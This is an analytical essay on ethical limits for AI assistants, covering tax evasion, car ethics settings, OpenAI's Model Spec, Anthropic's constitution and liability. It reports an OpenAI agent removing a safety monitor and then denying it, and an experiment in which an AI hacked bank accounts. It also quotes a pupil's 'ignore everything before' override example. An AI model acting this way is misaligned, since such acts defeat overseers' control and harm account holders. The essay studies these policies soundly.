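A utilitarian car also restricts its owner, but the pedestrians it would spare can do nothing for the owner in return. Making the restriction visible doesn't reduce the owner's risk, so the commitment gives a selfish buyer no reason to choose the car. Visibility may even be a disadvantage, since *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* notes that human drivers are more likely to deny right of way to self-driving cars than to other human drivers.

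An honest tax assistant is more like the car than the repairer's agent. Other taxpayers won't pay a household for using an assistant that cannot cheat. The tax authority could reward people who use a verified assistant, for example by auditing them less often. Suppose an audit costs an honest taxpayer $1,000 in time and fees, and using the assistant reduces the yearly chance of one from 5 to 1 per cent. The lower risk is worth $40 a year, which may attract people who were going to be honest anyway but won't persuade someone who expects to save $600 by hiding income.

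Restrictions that help the people who deal with each other can harm everyone else. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that even commitments that hurt the common good can evolve. If two landlords used pricing agents that visibly could not undercut each other, both could charge their tenants more, so each would have a selfish reason to want the restriction.

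## Setting ethical limits that the individual user cannot change

In the invented town from the first section, each resident gains by evading tax, but all of them are 100 dollars worse off if everyone does it. Residents can't solve this by choosing their assistants individually, but they can by agreeing that nobody's assistant will file a false return. Even a resident who would otherwise evade has a selfish reason to vote for that rule. This is the basic case for setting some limits that individual users can't change. People who exempt their own machine from a standard may still accept it if it binds everyone, much as many Californians voted to ban the kind of eggs they were buying.

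However, the rule has to bind more than half the town. If k of the 100 residents have assistants that always pay the tax, every resident gets services worth 2k dollars, but only those k residents pay the 100 dollars they owe. They are better off than in a town of evaders only if 2k > 100. An AI company can set limits that its own users cannot change, but it cannot set them for its rivals' users. Its limits are therefore not a common rule, and the argument from the town only partly supports them.

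### A knob for the car's ethics

Lawyers and philosophers first argued about this choice in connection with self-driving cars. In *The Ethical Knob*, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor (2017) proposed letting the passenger decide. Their imaginary car has a knob that runs from altruist, which favours other people, through impartial to egoist, which favours the passenger. The manufacturer would only have to ensure that the car followed the passenger's choice. One attraction is that the law often excuses drivers who harm someone else to save their own lives, whereas a programmer who made the same choice months earlier and was never in danger is harder to excuse.

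In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017), Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued against letting owners choose their car's ethics setting. They expected personal settings to create a prisoner's dilemma, in which even people who would prefer a moral setting have reason to protect themselves because others do. They concluded that a government should require one setting that minimises everyone's risk. They argued that a setting that might sacrifice you is still in your own interest, even if you aren't altruistic, when it also applies to every car that might hit you.

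In the country of a million car owners from the section on cars, suppose 60 per cent of owners turn the knob to impartial and 40 per cent to egoist. An impartial owner then faces a yearly risk of about 50 in a million, and an egoist about 40. Everyone's risk would be 10 in a million if the impartial setting were mandatory, and 100 if all cars protected their passengers. Even an optional setting would therefore save many lives if enough people used it.

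A knob would probably also put off fewer buyers than the compulsory self-sacrifice that participants in the American surveys disliked.

In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 common rules for automated driving, but it did not adopt the utilitarian rule. The rules prohibit choosing victims by personal features such as age or sex, and offsetting victims against one another. But the commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It also said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved, which seems to rule out the egoist setting, at least when the victim is a bystander.

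The German parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. Driverless vehicles must have a system that is designed to avoid and reduce harm and that puts human life above property. If danger to one person or another is unavoidable, the system may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The law has no rule on whether a car should kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians. Legislators could agree more easily on what the car must not consider than on this dilemma, which most of the surveys used.

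### How AI companies rank instructions

Developers of language models face a similar choice across a much wider range of decisions, and they have mostly combined the two approaches by fixing a few rules for everyone and letting businesses and users adjust the rest. OpenAI sets out its rules in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* illustrates the difference with a user who wants help making a bomb and one who wants the model to insult them for fun. The model should refuse to help make the bomb whatever the user says. Its default is to avoid abuse, but it should normally agree to insult a user who asks for it.

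In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) put *root* rules at the top of the ranking, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Most prohibit conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, physically hurt people, break the law or undermine the ranking itself. Next come *system* rules, which only OpenAI can set or change, followed by instructions from *developers* (the businesses that build products on the model) and then from users. *Guidelines* come last, and users can override them implicitly. Asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for instance, allows it to swear.

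In one example in that version, a business tells the model to tutor a pupil of about 14 in algebra by giving hints and never the full solution. The pupil types an instruction to ignore everything before and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, because the business's instructions take priority over the pupil's. This limit is set above the user but has nothing to do with catastrophe, and the pupil might well endorse it when there is no homework to finish.

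Under the ranking, a later instruction normally overrides an earlier one from the same level, so a taxpayer who writes "always be honest" in January can still ask for something dishonest in April and cancel the earlier instruction. But if a tax software company, as the developer, gave the same instruction, its customers could not cancel it. Taxpayers who expect to be tempted could bind themselves by choosing that company's product, although they could still stop using it.

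OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. Its explanation of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on obeying the law and protecting private information. The new version also moves the rule about limiting side effects from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it.

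The new version addresses how the model should decide what a user "really" wants. The model may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI therefore rejects the reflective assistant as a justification for refusals. If the model declines to file a false return, it must base the refusal on a rule about law or harm rather than a theory about what the taxpayer would want on reflection.

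Anthropic's constitution for Claude also combines non-negotiable "hard constraints" with behaviour that businesses and users can adjust, as Ao and Wu point out in comparing the leading developers' policies. The constraints cover a handful of extreme cases, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties or helping a small group seize illegitimate power. Businesses can restrict or expand what Claude does by default, and users can make further changes within what the business allows. For most other ethical questions, Anthropic relies on Claude's judgement and character instead of detailed rules. Mowshowitz thinks the difference between this approach and OpenAI's emphasis on rules has, if anything, grown.

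Both companies are therefore quite permissive by design. They reserve their firmest limits for severe harm, and a person's request that a machine be slightly dishonest usually falls under a lower layer of rules.

### Where a lie for the user's benefit falls

Filing a false tax return is illegal, so under OpenAI's ranking a model that files one violates a root rule, and no instruction from the taxpayer or the software company should change that. But many lies are legal. Suppose someone selling a bicycle tells an assistant to write to a buyer, falsely, that two other people want it. OpenAI's 2025 version listed deception among the high-risk activities that a model acting on a user's behalf must avoid unless its instructions explicitly authorise them. Under that wording, the seller's instruction is enough to authorise the lie.

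Requiring users to ask for a lie may do some good by itself. If a model lies only on explicit instructions, users can't get it to lie just by turning a dial toward profit, as they could in the die-roll experiments, and a seller can't do so by saying "get me the best price" and not thinking about how.

Anthropic is stricter about what Claude says itself. Under the constitution, Claude should basically never tell lies, including white lies, to anyone it interacts with. Honesty is not formally a hard constraint, but Anthropic describes it as close to one. If Claude is messaging the buyer, it should not invent rival bidders, even though the buyer is not its principal. If the seller only wants a draft with invented bidders to send under their own name, the rule about Claude's own assertions does not settle whether Claude should write it. Claude then has to consider the harm, guided by professional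 standards that include not deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf.

The table summarises the comparison.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Limits no business or user can remove | Root and system rules, including obedience to the law | Hard constraints on a few extreme harms |
| What a business can adjust | Defaults at developer level and below | Many defaults, within Anthropic's policies |
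| What a user can adjust | User-level defaults and guidelines that the business has not fixed | Defaults that the business leaves open |
| Filing a false tax return | Barred by a root rule | Not a hard constraint, but contrary to Claude's honesty and professional standards |
| Telling a legal lie to a third party | Barred unless explicitly authorised (2025 version) | Claude should not tell it; drafting it is a matter of judgement |

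A rule based on the law is predictable, but it leaves out most everyday dishonesty. The model's judgement can cover cases such as a padded product review or an invented bidder, but users can't easily tell in advance what it will refuse, and a persistent user may persuade it to comply.

Microsoft published a draft AI code of conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Models must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

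The rule about failing a task would help in the cases where participants blamed the machine most. In those cases, a user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack bank accounts, when under the rule it should give up. But human control is a different aim from ethical conduct, because the taxpayer who types "leave out the cash" is also a human in control. A code that puts human control first must specify who should have that control and which of their orders a model should still refuse.

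These documents state what companies want from their models, but the models don't always comply. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. A week before the new version appeared, the company reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Measures aimed at the person giving the order

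In most of the experiments, the dishonesty seems to come from the principal. Besides setting limits inside the model, it therefore makes sense to change what principals find easy to ask for and what happens to them when they ask.

The easiest measure is an interface that makes people state a dishonest request openly, but it shouldn't ask too often. OpenAI's 2025 version warns that a model that seeks confirmation for every trivial step may train its users to approve everything without reading. A tax assistant should therefore save its direct question for something like an undeclared $2,000, because a user who is asked forty questions will quickly answer yes to all of them.

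Köbis and colleagues recommend giving people the option not to delegate. This option costs little to provide, but a business that buys an assistant for its staff may not offer it to them.

Records of instructions would help investigators. OpenAI's 2025 version proposed a similar record for long tasks, to prevent misunderstandings and allow audits. The user and the model would agree on what the model could do, and the system would record the agreement in a standard form, including which tools the model could use, how much it could spend and when it had to stop. A similar record for a tax return could show who decided to leave out the cash. But it would also contain details of the user's finances, and honest users have good reason not to want a company to keep those for years.

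Records are of little use if nobody looks at them, and current policy gives the model almost no role in reporting misuse. OpenAI's 2025 policy forbids its models to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. Anthropic likewise tells Claude to basically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. A sensible reason for this is that a model that reported its suspicions would accuse many innocent people. OpenAI itself monitors use automatically and may refer a case to the police after human review, but only if it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm or a similarly severe danger to the public.

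People therefore have to raise the alarm, as observers did in the flagging experiment even though they lost something by doing so. Legal protection reduces what they stand to lose. In the United States, the Taxpayer First Act of 2019 forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report the employer's underpayment of tax. The act could protect a bookkeeper who reads a company's chatbot records and reports an order to hide income. A household that gives its chatbot the same order has no such employee to report it.

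Liability can fall on the principal or the machine's maker, and American authorities have pursued both. The Justice Department sued RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, in 2024 and added several large landlords to the case in 2025. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement without admitting wrongdoing. The company would stop using competitors' current private data to set rents, change features that discouraged landlords from lowering prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. Landlords could still ask for the highest rent they can get, but the settlement would restrict how the software could help them get it.

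In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, accused a small company called Rytr of selling a tool that wrote detailed product reviews from so little user input that they would almost certainly contain falsehoods. Rytr agreed to stop offering the tool. In December 2025, under new leadership, the commission set aside its order against Rytr, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the possibility of misuse was not enough to condemn a tool. The case is therefore not a precedent for holding a developer responsible for what its users might do with a general writing tool.

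Holding developers responsible also affects honest users. Suppose a company earns v from each customer and can't tell which of those making a certain request are dishonest. Let π be the share who are, q the chance that the authorities trace a false return to the company, and L what the company must then pay. It does better to refuse the request whenever

πqL > v.

If v is $50, q is 10 per cent and L is the $600 in lost tax, the company will refuse only when more than 83 per cent of those asking are dishonest. If the law raises L to $6,000, the company will refuse when slightly more than 8 per cent are dishonest, and at that threshold it will turn away about eleven honest customers for every dishonest one. The right penalty is somewhere between these two, depending on how well the software can distinguish honest customers from dishonest ones. It can do this better if it asks the user directly,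 because a user who answers "file it anyway" is clearly dishonest.

### Who has the right to set the limits

Even when most people endorse a rule, someone has to write it. The German rules for cars came from a commission with public members and then from an elected parliament, whereas the rules for chatbots come mainly from the companies that sell them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers. The company invites public comments but decides which ones to act on. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little independent guidance on writing such documents, although developers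 around the world now publish them.

Companies also have interests of their own. In the 2025 version, OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its three goals for the document. This can produce good rules, since a company that fears lawsuits will not want its model to file false returns. But it also gives the company a reason to be most careful about what makes headlines and less careful about small harms that nobody traces back to it, such as padded expense claims. OpenAI does forbid its models to pursue revenue for the company. For example, a model should not push a user who is short of money towards a paid plan.

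The same document relies on competition to discipline businesses that restrict their users too much, because those users can go elsewhere. Competition does little to protect third parties when the rules are too lax. The taxpayers who lose from somebody else's false return, for example, are not the assistant's customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

Moral disagreement limits how far any common rule should go. OpenAI's 2025 version includes an example in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should help without adding a moral judgement. Many people think selling tobacco is wrong, but it is legal, and a company that imposed its own view on hundreds of millions of users would have an influence that nobody voted for. The social dilemma argument does not support a rule against helping, because it applies only where most people endorse a standard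 for everyone and are tempted to exempt themselves, as with honest tax reporting. Much of what people call unethical does not meet that condition, and the case for leaving those choices to the user is strong.

Law-Following AI proposes relying on the law, which avoids asking a company to decide what is right. A legislature can at least claim to speak for the people it binds, and voters can replace it. But laws can be unjust, and tests have found current models refusing to help users get around rules that no reasonable person would defend. A developer could partly meet this objection by having the model explain a bad rule, draft an appeal against it and set out lawful ways around it, while still declining to lie to the official who enforces it.

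### Leaving for a model without limits

Users who dislike a limit can look for a model without it. Anyone can download some capable models and retrain them to refuse nothing. Ao and Wu cite the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that less constrained systems may outcompete others because they can behave well when that benefits them and still take profitable actions that others rule out. If that happens, a careful company loses customers and the cheating continues elsewhere.

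An ethical limit in the popular assistants could prevent most casual dishonesty even if every determined cheat switched to an unrestricted model. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, about 85 per cent of people cheated when they only had to turn a dial, and about 25 per cent did when they had to write out false rules. If the same people had taken part in both, some 60 in every 100 would have cheated only if they didn't have to spell it out. Those 60 are unlikely to search for an unrestricted model, install it and tell it to commit fraud, though the other 25 might. However, the stakes in these experiments were only a few cents, and a larger gain would make more people determined to cheat.

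For users determined to cheat, the limit has to be outside the assistant. Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, in which the tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half. People hardly ever evaded tax on income that an employer or bank had also reported to the authorities, but evasion was substantial on income that only they reported. Third-party reports work the same way whichever software prepares the return. They don't cover cash from work such as weekend repairs, so an assistant's own limits matter most for that income.

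### Accepting an AI that enforces the rules

Limits of this kind make a machine monitor its user's conduct, so it matters whether people will tolerate that. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) distinguish *moral compliance*, which means applying rules that somebody else has made, from moral decision-making. They ran five experiments with nearly 1,900 people.

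In the first four studies, participants read about a company that had appointed either an AI or a human to check that it kept to its ethical standards. The company's executives stood to gain from higher profits. People were somewhat more willing to buy from the company with the AI. For athletic shoes, their average intention to buy was 4.88 on a seven-point scale with the AI and 4.53 with an executive as the checker. Australian students showed the same pattern for milk and T-shirts. The gap was largest for a bank, at 5.24 against 4.21, on a measure that also included how appropriate people found the arrangement.

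Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to suspicion of human motives. Participants thought the bank's AI was much less likely than its human counterpart to have a hidden agenda. In the fourth experiment, the researchers tried to remove that advantage by telling some participants that the AI or the executive had put profit before ethics in the past. These participants were much less willing to buy, but the AI kept its small lead, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

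In the fifth experiment, 302 Americans moved a slider between a human called Everett and an AI called Evalu8 to show which would lead to more ethical outcomes at a clothing company, where 100 meant a complete preference for the AI. When the task was to enforce existing labour standards, the average was 46.9, which is close enough to 50 to be consistent with no preference. The average fell to 34.5 when the task was to decide what the standards should be, which clearly favours the human. Participants therefore found the AI more acceptable as a monitor than as a decision-maker, but they didn't prefer it to a human in either role.

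This result is more modest than the first four experiments suggest. In most of those, the human monitor was one of the company's own executives, whose pay depended on profit, so the AI may have looked good mainly by comparison. People's explanations in the fifth experiment fit this reading. In the enforcement version, 35 per cent mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, but 33 per cent said that moral questions need a human.

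The distinction gives some support to how developers have layered their rules. An assistant that applies a tax law passed by a parliament is closer to the role people accept than one that works out for itself what its user owes to society. But the participants were customers judging how a company should police itself, and the AI never checked anything they had done. Someone who is glad to have an AI inspect a clothing firm's suppliers may feel differently when it inspects their own tax deductions, a case Nyilasy and colleagues did not ask about.
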